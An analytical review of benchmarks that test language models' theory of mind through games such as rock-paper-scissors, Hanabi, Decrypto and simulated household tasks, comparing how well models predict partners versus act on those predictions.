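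Riemer and colleagues tested this with Llama-3 70B Instruct, a 2024 model, by telling it the move its partner was about to make. They call this the oracle condition, and it removes any need to explore or predict. The games were rock-paper-scissors, the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the agent 10 points and the partner 7, and the other gives the reverse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 8 points each and two who defect get 5 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. They labeled the options with neutral letters, so the model couldn't rely on having read that paper beats rock.

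The partner again repeated a single move. The figures are regret per round, and the row for random play follows from the payoffs.

| Player and prompt | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.0 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| Tabular learner | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3, direct question | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3, chain of thought | 0.213 | 2.475 | 0.892 |
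| Llama-3, chain of thought with three worked examples | 0.121 | 0.526 | 2.773 |
| Llama-3, own prediction supplied | 0.256 | 1.613 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3, partner's real move supplied (oracle) | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Oracle, and told to maximise its points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| The same, without the payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |
| The same, without the record of earlier rounds | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |

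Even with the partner's real move in the prompt, Llama-3 did worse than a program that had to discover both the payoffs and the partner's behavior. In rock-paper-scissors, removing the payoffs made the model play slightly better, whereas removing the record of earlier rounds made it play worse than chance (last two rows). This suggests that the model was repeating replies that had scored well before and could not work out the right reply from the payoffs. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to reasoning over long prompts. That explanation fits the Prisoner's Dilemma results, where removing either the payoffs or the history helped a great deal, but not the rock-paper-scissors results, where the shortest prompt led to the worst play.

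These results support the objection. Llama-3 already knew what its partner was about to do in the oracle condition, so its mistakes there came from choosing its own move. Riemer and colleagues would reply that they define theory of mind by the problem it solves, and that how an agent solves the problem is irrelevant. This position is consistent, but it oddly implies that the tabular learner has the best theory of mind in most of these comparisons, even though it would play exactly the same way against a slot machine. Regret can show that an agent fails to adapt to its partner, but not that a failure to understand the partner is the cause.

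Using regret to judge an agent also assumes that it is trying to score as many points as possible. Most of the prompts didn't include this instruction, and adding it lowered Llama-3's regret in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns more points against a partner whose move never changes, so an agent that returns a partner's cooperation loses 2 points a round. With three worked examples, Llama-3 lost 2.773, more than it would have by choosing at random, so it must have been cooperating most of the time. This could be seen as poor play or as decency. Riemer and colleagues included games with different incentives partly to rule out a bias towards altruism, and altruism can't explain the losses in the Battle of the Sexes, where choosing the same option as the partner benefits both players.

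### Newer models and partners who respond

The gap in rock-paper-scissors had narrowed by 2024. Mistral Large 2, when asked directly, predicted 91.1% of moves and had a regret of 0.181, compared with 0.133 if it had followed its predictions. Its gap was still wide in the Battle of the Sexes, where the corresponding figures were 1.955 and 0.575.

The one trained reasoning model in the paper, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from early 2025, played about as well as the tabular learner against partners who repeated one move. Its regret was 0.074 in rock-paper-scissors, 0.126 in the Battle of the Sexes and 0.121 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in rock-paper-scissors it predicted only 63.7% of its partner's moves, and would have lost 0.544 per round by acting on those predictions. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict a partner's moves and the ability to play well against that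 partner don't imply each other. They may be right, but the wording of their prompts could have contributed to the gap. In their chain-of-thought prompt for predictions, they ask which option the other player chose and then tell the model to "choose the best action", which it could take as a request for its own move.

Partners who respond to the agent were harder to play against. In rock-paper-scissors, this kind of partner always plays the move that would have beaten the agent's last one. An agent that has just played rock can expect paper and should play scissors, so it has to consider its own effect on the partner. The tabular learner's regret was a little over 0.2 per round, compared with 1.0 for random play. None of the four language models tested, including the reasoning model, got below 0.90 with any prompt. The language models sometimes did much better in the Battle of the Sexes,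 where the partner copied the agent's last move. The reasoning model's regret there was 0.045 per round, and Mistral Large 2's was 0.032 with worked examples, compared with 0.468 for the tabular learner.

The paper also reports a regret of 4.789 per round for the reasoning model in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that copies the model's last move. This figure is probably an error. Against such a partner, an agent earns 8 points a round by always cooperating and about 5 by always defecting or alternating, so the regret can't be much more than 3.

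Riemer and colleagues tested only open models, the newest now well over a year old. Their experiments show that a language model can predict a partner accurately and still play as if it had not, but not how often this happens in current models or in situations where understanding the partner is the difficult part.

Researchers can use stories to test for the gap without payoffs, exploration or a hundred rounds of history. SimpleToM, a 2024 benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues, contrasts questions about what a character knows with questions that require the model to apply the answer, such as what the character will do next. In Kailey's case, the model might correctly answer that she doesn't know about the move to Ines's flat and then predict that she will turn up there. Juneja and colleagues cite SimpleToM as confirming a stark gap between the two kinds of question, and an earlier test, T4D,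 as finding that models track beliefs but fail to act on them. These findings make it less likely that the gap is only a side effect of matrix games. But predicting what Kailey will do is still what Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind, and a model answering questions about a SimpleToM story has no partner to adapt to.

### What a better test would need

Riemer and colleagues want tests in which a model has to adapt to its partner. They propose checking whether a game qualifies by finding the best strategy against one randomly chosen partner and using it against another. If the player loses nothing by this, the game doesn't reward adapting. In rock-paper-scissors with partners who repeat one move, "always paper" has a regret (the payoff lost compared with the best strategy) of 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors. The average is 1.0 per round, as much as a player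 loses by ignoring the partner altogether.

They suggest measuring the two abilities separately in cooperative games such as Hanabi and Codenames. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The literal measure would be how accurately a player works out its own cards from what the others do, and the functional measure would be how far the team's score falls short of the best possible. In 2026, two groups studied the same problem in simulated environments instead of card games.

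### Three hundred household tasks

EnactToM, the benchmark by Juneja and colleagues, has 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household, most of them involving three agents. Each agent has private information, can send only a few messages, and cannot enter certain rooms. In 57% of the tasks, an agent can message only particular partners. Half the tasks are purely cooperative, and in the other half the agents also have private objectives.

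The designers use an operator $K$ to specify who has to know what. The formula $K_a(\phi)$ means that agent $a$ knows the fact $\phi$, because it has seen it or someone has told it. $K_a(K_b(\phi))$ means that $a$ knows that $b$ knows it. Of the tasks, 112 have one layer of $K$, 79 have two and 109 have three. Juneja and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand, and in 49 the outermost agent could not observe the fact directly.

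Each task yields two scores. The functional score measures whether the objects end up in the right state, such as the bowl on the table and the cabinet open. The literal score measures how well each agent answers questions after the episode about what another agent knows, such as whether agent 2 would report that the cabinet is open. Every model attempts each task three times, and Juneja and colleagues emphasise the share of tasks in which all three attempts succeed.

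A coding agent wrote the tasks, using existing ones as examples. Tasks that GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed made up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 did not complete all their runs, and the missing attempts count as failures.

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: reporting | Hard: acting | Hard: reporting |
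|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

On the hard set, no model solved any task in all three attempts, though on average the models correctly answered 45.0% of the questions about what others knew. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often say what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

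Much of this gap comes from how they selected the tasks. They accepted a task only if their target model failed it with partial information and succeeded when every agent knew all the secrets. The second condition is a good control because it excludes tasks that are impossible or too hard to carry out physically. But the first condition lowers the acting scores by selecting tasks where the model failed to act correctly, and no similar filter lowered the reporting scores. On the standard set, where the selection was milder, the average scores for acting and reporting are almost the same. Four of the seven models did better at acting than at reporting, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both.

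The zeros are also unsurprising when success rates are this low. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts will succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000. The published percentages imply that each model attempted 40 tasks per set, not all 150. Gemini-Pro succeeded in 8 of its 120 attempts on the hard set, each time on a different task.

The questions also come late, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent had the belief in time to use it. The agent may have found out what its partner knows only from the last few messages. Some questions may not distinguish what an agent knows from what it believes its partner knows. If agent 2 knows that the cabinet is open, another agent can answer correctly by reporting the state of the cabinet. FANToM was designed to avoid this merging problem.

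The records of individual episodes are more persuasive than the comparison of scores. In one task, agent 0 knows that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but it can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows where the frame is but not which cabinet it belongs on. Agent 0 spends the first turns looking for objects and sends no message. At turn 5, agent 1 guesses and asks agent 2 to put the frame on cabinet 40, which agent 2 does at turn 10. Agent 0 doesn't mention cabinet 43 until turn 16, when the episode is nearly over and agent 2 has no messages left. Agent 0 only had to notice that the others lacked a fact they needed, which doesn't require a long calculation.

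Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed episodes and classified 37 as breakdowns of this general kind. Agents withheld a fact until it was too late, used scarce messages on someone they couldn't reach, or asked a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter. Some cases are weaker evidence. In one, an agent opened a fridge and never told the teammate who was supposed to know about it. That lapse could not have failed the task by itself, because success depends only on the physical state of the house.

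A further experiment suggests that deciding what to tell whom is part of the difficulty. Normally, an agent's private information contains facts and restrictions but no advice on how to coordinate. When Juneja and colleagues let it include instructions, such as asking agent 1 to open the fridge and passing the result to agent 2, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Models had trouble at every depth of nested knowledge, and difficulty did not simply increase with the number of layers.

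### Steering a partner towards a box

In EnactToM, agents mostly need to notice what others don't know. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a benchmark that requires one agent to change what another believes. Two agents, a "subject" and a "participant", share a virtual room with two similar boxes, one of which contains a reward. Only the subject knows which one. Over ten rounds, both agents can move, turn and show facial expressions. In rounds 3, 6 and 9, the participant also asks a question and the subject answers it. After the last round, the box closer to the participant opens.

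In the cooperative condition, the subject should guide the participant to the reward, and in the competitive condition it should keep the participant away. Yan and colleagues also vary how the subject should reason. At level 0 it acts on its own preferences without considering how its behaviour will look, and at level 1 it considers what the participant believes and tries to influence it. They predict that a competitive subject at level 0 will walk towards the reward and so reveal where it is, while one at level 1 will use misleading movements, looks and words to send the participant to the empty box. They therefore expect the participant to find the reward in every condition except the competitive one at level 1.

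The main score is the share of trials that end as predicted. If $p_i$ is 1 when the participant in trial $i$ gets the reward, −1 when it gets the empty box and 0 when it ends up equally far from both, and $y_c$ is the predicted result for condition $c$, then over $N$ trials

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[p_i = y_c]$$

Yan and colleagues ran 50 trials in each of the four conditions for every model. They tested eleven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, along with the text-only Llama-3.1 8B and PCM-LLM, a hybrid system with a separate theory-of-mind module. The vision-language models failed to produce the predicted outcomes, and telling the subject which level to reason at did not reliably change its behaviour.

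To find where the models failed, Yan and colleagues scored the signals separately from the outcome, checking whether the subject's gaze and path pointed towards the reward and whether the participant's choice followed them. Most models gave no coherent direction with their movements or gaze, and when there was a usable signal, the participants failed to act on it. Some models had more basic problems. With three of them, the participant ended more than half of its trials equally far from both boxes, and several others tended to choose the same box wherever the reward was. Removing the images made almost no difference to MiniCPM 8B, and InternVL 8B gave better signals without them.

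Yan and colleagues included PCM-LLM to show that the task was feasible, and it succeeded in every condition. They suggest that an explicit link between belief and action is sufficient for tasks of this type. But PCM-LLM was not meant as a like-for-like competitor, and the comparison can't establish that the other models did worse because they lacked this link. The largest vision-language model they tested has 14 billion parameters, so the result is also weak evidence about frontier systems.

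MOSAIC is weaker evidence for the gap than the title *Belief Without Behavior* suggests, because none of its scores measures whether a model's beliefs about the other agent are correct. A subject that walks aimlessly may or may not have a good idea of what the participant believes. The prediction for the deceptive condition also depends on the participant trusting the subject's signals. A participant who suspected a trick and went to the other box would find the reward, and the trial would count as a failure even though the participant had reasoned one step further than the designers expected.

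## Hanabi: inferring what a partner's hint means

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Everyone holds their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, each running in order from 1 to 5. On their turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in one other player's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a stack. Each card played in the right order scores a point, up to a maximum of 25. If a player plays a wrong card, the team loses that card and one of its three lives.

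Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed the game as a test for AI because reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions is central to it. They calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need, so a good team has to infer more from a hint than it literally states.

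### One red card

Suppose Omar and Ines have just started a two-player game. The stacks are empty, so only a 1 can be played. Omar tells Ines that only her second card is red. Each colour has ten cards: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Before Ines takes Omar's hand into account, the chance that her red card is a 1 is therefore 3 in 10. If his only red card is a 1, the chance falls to 2 in 9, and if it is a 4, the chance rises to 3 in 9.

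Ines can't do better than this by counting, and at these odds she would probably lose a life by playing the card. But she can also consider why Omar chose this hint. Let $h$ be the probability that he would give it if the card were a 1, and $q$ the probability that he would give it if the card were any other red card. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{red 1} \mid \text{hint}) = \frac{0.3\,h}{0.3\,h + 0.7\,q}$$

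With the same cards, Ines's estimate depends on how she thinks Omar chooses his hints. If he only hints at playable cards, $q$ is 0 and the card must be the red 1. If he is as likely to point out a useless card as a playable one, $q$ equals $h$ and the chance that it is the red 1 is back to 3 in 10. If he is four times as likely to point out a playable one, the chance is 63%.

Ines might wonder why Omar didn't say that the card was a 1, which would have made it safe to play without any inference. Perhaps he trusted her to work out the rank and wanted her to know the colour too. Bard and colleagues describe a position in which the colour is clearly the better hint. The partner holds a playable red 1 and an unplayable yellow 1. Naming the colour picks out only the playable card, while naming the rank would point to both. The partner might also work out from the choice of colour that she holds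 another 1 that she shouldn't play.

Omar can see that the card is a red 1, but he has to predict what Ines will believe when he calls it red. This is a second-order step, because her belief about the card depends on what she thinks he believes and intends. If the card were a red 4, the hint would still be true, but Ines would assume it was a 1, play it and lose a life. If she held a red 3 as well as the red 1, the hint would cover both, and Omar would have to consider which one she would play.

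Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Kailey joins the game and plays after Ines. The white 2 is the only 2 the team can currently play, but Omar tells Kailey that she has a 2 when her card is the red 2. Kailey will probably think it is the white 2 and play it by mistake. Ines can see Kailey's card, so she expects this mistake and has to work out why Omar would set it up. The best explanation is that Ines holds the red 1, probably as her newest card, and that Omar expects her to play it first. If she does, Kailey can play the red 2, and the team will have played two cards using one hint token.

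### Counting cards and agreeing on a code

A team can score well without inferring what a partner means by a hint, because some of the skill in Hanabi is card logic that works the same with any partner. If both green 2s are in the discard pile, the higher green cards are useless. If a partner points out your red cards and leaves one card out, that card isn't red.

Players can also agree in advance on what hints mean. Bard and colleagues describe HatBot, a program that takes this to an extreme. In a five-player game, each player holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, which gives eight possible actions that the code can number from 0 to 7. The hinter works out the best action for each of the other four players, adds up the four numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. The hinter can name a colour or a rank to any of those four players, which makes eight kinds of hint,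 so each remainder can have its own kind.

If the four actions are numbered 3, 6, 1 and 5, they add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. The player who should take action 6 can see the other three hands and work out that their numbers are 3, 1 and 5, which add up to 9 and leave a remainder of 1. Subtracting 1 from the 7 conveyed by the hint gives 6. The other three players can do the same calculation, so one hint gives all four an instruction, including the three whose cards it did not mention.

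A related program, WTFWThat, uses a code of this type to describe cards rather than recommend actions. With five players, it averages 24.89 points out of 25 and gets a perfect score in 91.5% of games. Because its players all follow the same code, they can decode hints without having to infer a partner's reasoning.

Inference about a particular partner matters when there is no such agreement, or when a player isn't sure the partner will keep to it. Bard and colleagues note that even in their first game, beginners hint at playable cards and confidently play cards they know only partly, because they assume the hint had a purpose. Bard and colleagues take this as a sign that theory of mind is central to how people learn Hanabi, though they admit it is hard to quantify. Conventions often start from such reasoning too, but once a group has agreed that a colour hint marks a playable card, a player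 can follow the rule without repeating the reasoning and get the same score.

### Good players who cannot play together

Bard and colleagues found the same problem in agents that had learned the game by trial and error. One type of agent, ACHA, trained for 20 billion turns and averaged 22.73 points in two-player self-play, where an agent's partner is a copy of itself. They tested cross-play, where the partners are different agents, with ten ACHA agents from independent training runs and one agent of another type, Rainbow. Each scored 20 or more with its own copy, but scores dropped sharply with the others, and some agents scored essentially zero with every other agent.

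The agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used the colour to indicate which card to play. If the first agent hinted at a discard, the second would treat the hint as an instruction to play. Hand-written programs had similar trouble. SmartBot reasons carefully about what the other players know, but it assumes that they all follow its own rules. When they don't, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible identity. In early trials with ACHA agents as partners, SmartBot crashed every time.

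The scoring somewhat exaggerates the drop. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules and give zero to a team that loses all its lives, whereas many other researchers let the team keep its points. Bard and colleagues say the choice of scoring makes a considerable difference in cross-play. The agents also couldn't learn about a new partner, since neither type used any record of how that partner had played before. The drop therefore shows that their self-play scores depended on a shared code, but it isn't a measure of how well they could have adapted with more information.

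Good cross-play doesn't establish theory of mind either. Rainbow agents from separate runs learned nearly identical strategies, mostly using rank hints to indicate that the newest card was playable. Two agents from different runs should therefore play well together simply because they share conventions.

The best two-player score, 23.92, came from the Bayesian Action Decoder, an agent that updates its beliefs about the cards by considering why its partner acted as it did. Ines does something very similar with the formula above, except that she has to estimate $h$ and $q$ from what she knows about Omar. The agent is in effect given both, because it updates using its partner's actual policy.

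Bard and colleagues propose a test in which the agent would have to make such estimates. Before playing with an unfamiliar team, it would watch ten games the team had played among themselves. An agent that understood its partners should then interpret the same hint that a card is red differently, depending on whether the team had used colour hints to mark cards to play or cards to discard.

### Seventeen language models

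Language models come to Hanabi with some knowledge of the game and of how people give hints. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each team size. They used three scaffolds, named after characters from Sherlock Holmes:

- Watson gives the agent the current position, the other players' cards, and what each player has learned directly from hints.
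- Sherlock adds a list, made by the game program, of the colours and ranks that each card could still have after the hints so far. It also gives strategy advice and asks the agent to calculate probabilities before it moves.
- Mycroft removes the list and the record of what others have learned. The agent has to work these out and write them down, and it gets its notes back on its next turn.

The table gives average scores over all team sizes, rounded to the nearest point. The small Qwen model appears both before and after training on Hanabi.

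| Model | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Grok-3-mini | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11 | 8 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | – | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | – | 5 | 2 |

With Watson, reasoning models generally scored above 13 and most non-reasoning models below 10. The extra material in Sherlock helped most of the reasoning models but lowered the scores of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3, which had been the weakest. Scores also tended to fall as teams got larger. Ramesh and colleagues compared the models with people by collecting 80,699 games logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The best models reached about the lower quartile of those scores, and experienced players score roughly 18 to 23. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so models released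 in 2026 would probably score higher.

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that language models still lag behind people at tasks that require theory of mind. The models do lag behind at Hanabi, but many of the reported errors are more basic than failures of theory of mind. Some models tried to play a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2, and explained that this would score three points. The researchers also had o4-mini judge how accurately two models kept their Mycroft notes in five-player games. Grok-3-mini scored 0.459 and o4-mini itself scored 0.252, both below 0.5, the level under which the researchers see room for improvement. These ratings fit the two models' game scores and suggest that much of the drop from Sherlock to Mycroft comes from poor record-keeping.

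The prompts also leave little room for the kind of inference Ines makes. In Watson, Ramesh and colleagues tell the agent to prioritize cards it knows are playable. In Sherlock, they tell it to start from the full deck and subtract the cards it can see, which for Ines's red card gives 3 in 10. The calculation has no step for considering why the partner chose the hint. The printed examples of both prompts describe the current position but not earlier moves, so the agent can't see who gave a hint or when. An agent that followed these instructions closely would be good at card logic but would often miss the point of a hint.

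Ramesh and colleagues did address the partner's reasons in one variant, which gave several copies of a model different jobs. One copy had to read the earlier moves and infer what its teammates intended, and another chose the move after reading all the advice. With Watson, the inferences were too generic to be useful. With Sherlock, they were bolder but unreliable. In two-player games, one run scored 23 and a few others scored below 10, so for two-player teams Ramesh and colleagues removed the copy that inferred intentions. Though only a small side experiment, this part of the study bears most directly on whether a model can work out what a partner means.

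### Mixed teams of language models

Ramesh and colleagues tested cross-play by putting one Grok-3-mini agent in teams of o4-mini agents. With Mycroft, the mixed teams scored about 1.7 points more than teams of o4-mini alone, between the self-play averages of 11.3 for o4-mini and 14.9 for Grok-3-mini. The mixed teams showed no sign of the collapse that Bard and colleagues saw, and Ramesh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that language models cooperate more robustly with different partners.

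That may be right, but the result has simpler explanations. The models have probably learned from similar texts about Hanabi, so they may share conventions before they start, much as the Rainbow agents did. Models that mostly give and interpret hints literally also have no private conventions for a partner to misread. A stronger player will improve a team just by making fewer mistakes with its own cards. The teams also kept their points after losing all their lives, so any failure of coordination hurt their scores less than it would have under the scoring that Bard and colleagues used. One pair of models is not enough to separate these explanations. It would help to pair models that have been shown to use hints differently and see whether either one adjusts.

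### Training a small model on Hanabi moves

Ramesh and colleagues released two sets of training data from their experiments. HanabiLogs contains 1,520 games with the prompts and the models' responses, and HanabiRewards contains 560 games in which a language model rated every legal move from −1 to 1. They used both sets to train Qwen3-4B, a small model without special training in reasoning, and tested it on deals it had not seen.

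On the first turn of a game before training, the model's partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1, both playable. The model considered pointing them out but rejected the hint as redundant, reasoning that the partner already knew about the cards from looking at its own hand. It gave a useless hint about 3s instead. The model had assumed that its partner could see the same cards it could, which is the merging error that Kim and colleagues designed FANToM to catch. After learning to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini, the model pointed out the 1s and explained that its partner lacked the information to identify them.

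Imitation raised the small model's average score with Sherlock by only about 1 point. Ramesh and colleagues report much larger gains from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries moves and gets rewards based on o3's ratings. Its score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 with Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft. It still scored about 3 points below o4-mini, but with Sherlock it scored about 4 points above GPT-4.1.

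It is hard to tell whether the model improved its card logic, picked up o3's conventions, or became better at considering what its partner knows, because the rewards reflect what o3 considers a good move. The training also raised the share of games won from about 61% to about 72% in a different game, where ten agents guess numbers that have to add up to a hidden target. Agents in that game see only whether the group's total is too high or too low, not each other's guesses, so the gain shows better coordination but is weak evidence that the model got better at interpreting a partner's message.

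### Asking players for their reasons

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025) tried to measure the inference itself. Each of 14 models played 30 to 50 games in a team of five copies of itself. Whenever an agent gave a hint, it also wrote down its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down why it thought the other agent had given the hint.

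In the red card example, Omar might write that he wants Ines to play her red 1, and that she will realise it is playable. Ines might write that Omar wants her to play her second card. A language model, which Liang and colleagues don't name, then compares the statements and gives two scores. The first-order score depends on how well Ines's interpretation matches Omar's reason, and the second-order score on how well Omar's prediction matches her interpretation. If Ines had written that Omar was warning her not to discard the card, both scores would be low.

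All 14 models were better at interpreting a partner's hints (first-order) than at predicting how a partner would interpret theirs (second-order). DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.1 out of 100 on the first measure and 68.3 on the second. Across the models, game scores correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that accurately interpreting a partner matters more for collaboration than predicting how the partner will interpret you.

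The evidence for that comparison is weak. Both correlations can be reproduced from the 14 models' average scores, so they reflect differences between models rather than between hints that worked and hints that failed. With so few models, a standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The two measures are also correlated at about 0.84, and both depend on the same statement by the player who received the hint. If Ines's interpretations are erratic, Omar will get a low second-order score however carefully he thinks about her.

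General ability, rather than theory of mind, could also explain the correlation. A more capable model is likely to count cards better, make fewer illegal or reckless plays, and write clearer explanations, so it would score higher on everything even if its explanations had no effect on its moves. Some individual results suggest that the link is loose. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-highest second-order score and a good first-order score of 81.7, but its teams averaged only 7.2 points out of 100 in the game, or 1.8 on Hanabi's usual scale. QwQ-32B was ten points worse at predicting interpretations but scored almost four times as much in the game.

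The game scores were generally low. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 30 out of 100, or 7.5 out of 25. Ramesh and colleagues got 14.2 from the same model in two-player games with their simplest scaffold, and they note that an earlier benchmark had reported 6. The rules and prompts differ, and Liang and colleagues tell their agents that five players hold five cards each instead of the usual four. But with scores this far apart, it is risky to treat any one of them as a measure of how well a model understands its partners.

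Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model used as judge may also give high scores to statements that sound alike. "To help my teammate find a playable card" would fit most hints in Hanabi, and two copies of one model will often produce similar wording. An agent can also interpret its copy correctly by working out what it would have meant by the same hint, which works less well with a partner who thinks differently. The stated reason may not be the real one either, since the agent might choose its hint from habit and write an explanation that fits.

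Liang and colleagues could get stronger evidence from the same kind of games by comparing hints within one model. If teams of DeepSeek-R1 play the right card more often after the receiver interprets a hint correctly, in positions where card logic alone doesn't determine the right play, general ability can't explain the difference. Mixing models within a team would then show whether the interpretations still match when a player can't assume its partner reasons the same way.

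## Decrypto and Codenames: hints judged by what each listener knows

Hanabi players are all on the same team, but in the board game Decrypto an opponent also hears every hint, so a player has to help a teammate without helping the opponent. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns a three-player version of the game into a test for language models.

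Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same for the whole game. Each turn, Alice gets a secret code of three different digits and gives one hint for each digit, in order. Each hint is a word or two related in meaning to the keyword with that number. Bob and Eve both see the hints and separately guess the code, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. All three players then see the guesses and the real code. Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or if she guesses right twice. Alice and Bob win if neither happens in eight turns.

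On the first turn, Eve can only guess among the 24 possible codes. After that, she has a growing record of which hints went with which number.

### One turn with two listeners

In a sample game from Lupu and colleagues, the keywords are 1 condition, 2 task, 3 issue and 4 device. The first code is 3-1-4, and Alice's hints are "problem", "pristine" and "iphone". Bob guesses the code correctly and Eve doesn't. The second code is 3-4-1, and Alice's hints are "github", "xbox" and "shampoo". Bob can work out that programmers report issues on GitHub, that an Xbox is a device, and that conditioner goes with shampoo. Eve doesn't know the keywords, so she can only compare these hints with the three earlier ones. An Xbox is like an iPhone, and shampoo might make something pristine, but "github" has no obvious link to "problem" without the keyword "issue". She guesses 2-4-1, getting one digit wrong.

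A sample prompt in the same paper has the same keywords and codes but plainer hints. The first three are "problem", "status" and "machine", and the next three are "conflict", "tool" and "state". Bob would decode these easily, but so would Eve, because each new hint is close in meaning to an old one. Alice does better with hints that Bob can connect to the keyword but that don't resemble her earlier hints. She also has to consider what Bob knows, since "github" is useless if he has never heard of the site.

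Lupu and colleagues wanted a game that is easy in every respect except reasoning about the other players. Decrypto needs no arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and it relies on word association, which language models are good at. Models can still make simple mistakes, though. In one game shown in the paper, Llama 3.1-8B played Eve and matched all three hints to the right numbers, but gave the digits in the wrong order.

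### Why Bob should think about Eve

Lupu and colleagues analyse the game with the rational speech act framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In this framework, listeners interpret words through the same kind of Bayesian inference that Ines applied to Omar's hint about her red card.

The framework starts from an imaginary literal listener, who only checks which meanings fit the words. Let $u$ be Alice's three hints and $m$ a possible code. The literal listener's probability $P_{\text{Lit}}(m \mid u)$ is zero for codes that don't fit the hints and equal for all those that do. Alice then weighs two aims:

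$$U(u, m) = \beta \log P_{\text{Lit}}(m \mid u) + \varepsilon \log\big(1 - P_{\text{Eve}}(m \mid u)\big)$$

The first term is higher when the hints are clear to someone who knows the keywords, and the second is higher when Eve is unlikely to guess the code. The weights $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on how damaging a misunderstanding or an interception would be on that turn. Alice chooses hints with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U(u,m)}$, so she picks the best hints more reliably when $\lambda$ is larger.

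Bob reasons backwards from her choice. If all codes are about equally easy to hint at, his probability for each one is

$$P_{\text{Bob}}(m \mid u) \propto P_{\text{Lit}}(m \mid u)^{\lambda\beta}\,\big(1 - P_{\text{Eve}}(m \mid u)\big)^{\lambda\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, and Alice's hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". "Fusion" could mean nuclear fusion in a star or a style of jazz, so the codes 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 fit the hints equally well. Suppose also that Alice's earlier hints for star were about the sun, so Eve would guess 1-3-4 with probability 0.6 and 2-3-4 with probability 0.1. With $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ all equal to 1, the two codes get weights of 0.4 and 0.9, and Bob should give jazz a probability of 69%, because if Alice had meant star, she would probably have avoided a hint that Eve could connect to star so easily.

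Bob's best guess therefore depends on a second-order belief: what Alice believes Eve will think. He can ignore Eve on the first turn, when she is equally likely to guess any code. He can also ignore her on the eighth turn if she hasn't intercepted a code yet, because a single interception can't lose the game.

Perfect play requires this, but Bob can still do fairly well without ever thinking about Eve, because the second factor makes no difference when only one code fits the hints. A correct guess by Bob is therefore weak evidence of second-order reasoning unless the hints were ambiguous and Eve's record of earlier hints favoured one reading.

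### The Smarties task with keywords

Lupu and colleagues also stopped the game to put questions to the players. Their first experiment adapts the Smarties task, with the hidden keywords taking the place of the unexpected contents of the box. On every turn after the first, they gave Eve three separate prompts:

- Prompt A asks her to guess the four keywords.
- Prompt B reveals the keywords and asks what she thought they were before the reveal.
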